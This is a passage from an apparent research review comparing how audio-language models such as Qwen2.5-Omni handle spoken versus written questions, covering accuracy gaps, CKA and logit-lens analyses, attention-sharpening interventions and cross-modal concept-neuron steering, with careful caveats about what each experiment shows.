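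| Model | Text | Speech | Direction, worst three | Direction, all | Length, worst three | Length, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 43.6 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 38.7 | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 47.9 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 38.9 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B, all weights | 41.1 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, LoRA | 53.2 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 42.9 | 40.0 |

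Matching the direction of the text vectors helped in five of eight cases, while matching their length nearly always did harm. However, the text vectors come from a written copy of the same question, so the intervention also gives the model the correct words. In one example, a model mistook "Brittany" for "Britain" and answered correctly after the change. The written word may have just corrected the misheard one, so the example doesn't show that better alignment helps the model use words it has heard correctly.

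Hsu and colleagues gave four models the same questions in spoken and written form. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 72.7% of a set of reasoning questions correctly from text and 59.9% from speech. The gap was largest, at 37.6 points, on puzzles about who is lying, and there was no gap on navigation questions. When a separate system transcribed the recordings and Qwen2.5-Omni read the transcripts, it scored 7.5 points higher than it did from speech. This means that much of the gap on these questions can't be due to words that are inaudible in the recordings.

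To compare speech and text states, Hsu and colleagues matched each word with its part of the recording and used centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

K is a table of the dot products between the speech states at every pair of positions, after centring, and L is the same table for text. ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖K‖ and ‖L‖ are the overall sizes of the two tables. CKA is high when positions with similar states in the text also have similar states in the speech. CKA was high in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o.

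They also used the logit lens to measure, at each layer, the margin between the probability of the right answer and that of the strongest wrong answer. On 233 questions that Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly only from text, the margin in the last six layers was 0.135 higher for text. On 107 that it answered correctly only from speech, the margin was 0.230 higher for speech. Models can therefore represent speech and text similarly and still reach different answers. But the researchers sorted the questions by final outcome, so some difference in the late layers was almost inevitable, and the comparison shows where the two versions diverge but not why.

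Their intervention concerned attention. At the last token, the late layers of Qwen2.5-Omni typically needed 3.7 times as many tokens to account for 90% of their attention with speech as with text. The researchers concentrated the attention within the recording while keeping its total constant:

pⱼ′ = pⱼ^(1/τ) / Σₖ pₖ^(1/τ)

Here pⱼ is token j's share of the attention paid to the recording, and τ was 0.6, which turns a 60:40 split between two tokens into about 66:34. The gap between the logits of the two possible answers grew in all four versions of the test, whichever answer was right, but only by 0.008 to 0.033. The experiment shows that late attention affects how firmly the model prefers an answer, but not that scattered attention causes the errors.

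The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because similarity can predict which models have a small gap even if it isn't enough to close the gap in any of them. Neither intervention shows whether alignment itself narrows the gap. One gave the model the words as well as aligning the states, and the other didn't change the alignment or establish any gain in accuracy. A fairer test would learn a general conversion from speech states to text states on some sentences and apply it to new ones. Hsu and colleagues tried a crude version, giving speech states the same means and spread as text states. Accuracy fell from 62.3% to 46.8% when they did this at the input, and to 61.2% when they did it at the last layer.

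Part of the disagreement may come from the measures used. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that most of a model's activity is unrelated to any one concept, so comparing entire vectors can hide what speech and text share. They compared recordings with written statements, such as an angry voice with "The speaker feels angry". Across three models, the cosine similarity of whole vectors barely distinguished matching pairs from mismatched ones, but the neurons that responded most distinctively to each emotion, language or animal sound overlapped much more for matching pairs.

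The researchers then changed these shared neurons while the model listened to a recording, using only differences between activations on written statements. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, this made the model report the target more often than changing random neurons did for 35 of 48 targets. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, it did so for only 7 of 24. In the most extreme case, Qwen2.5-Omni described every silent recording as a happy speaker. The change also worked when the researchers restricted it to the audio tokens, which suggests that it affects how the model interprets the sound rather than only promoting the word "happy" in the answer. However, the experiment used qualities of a sound and written descriptions of them, not the same words in spoken and written form.
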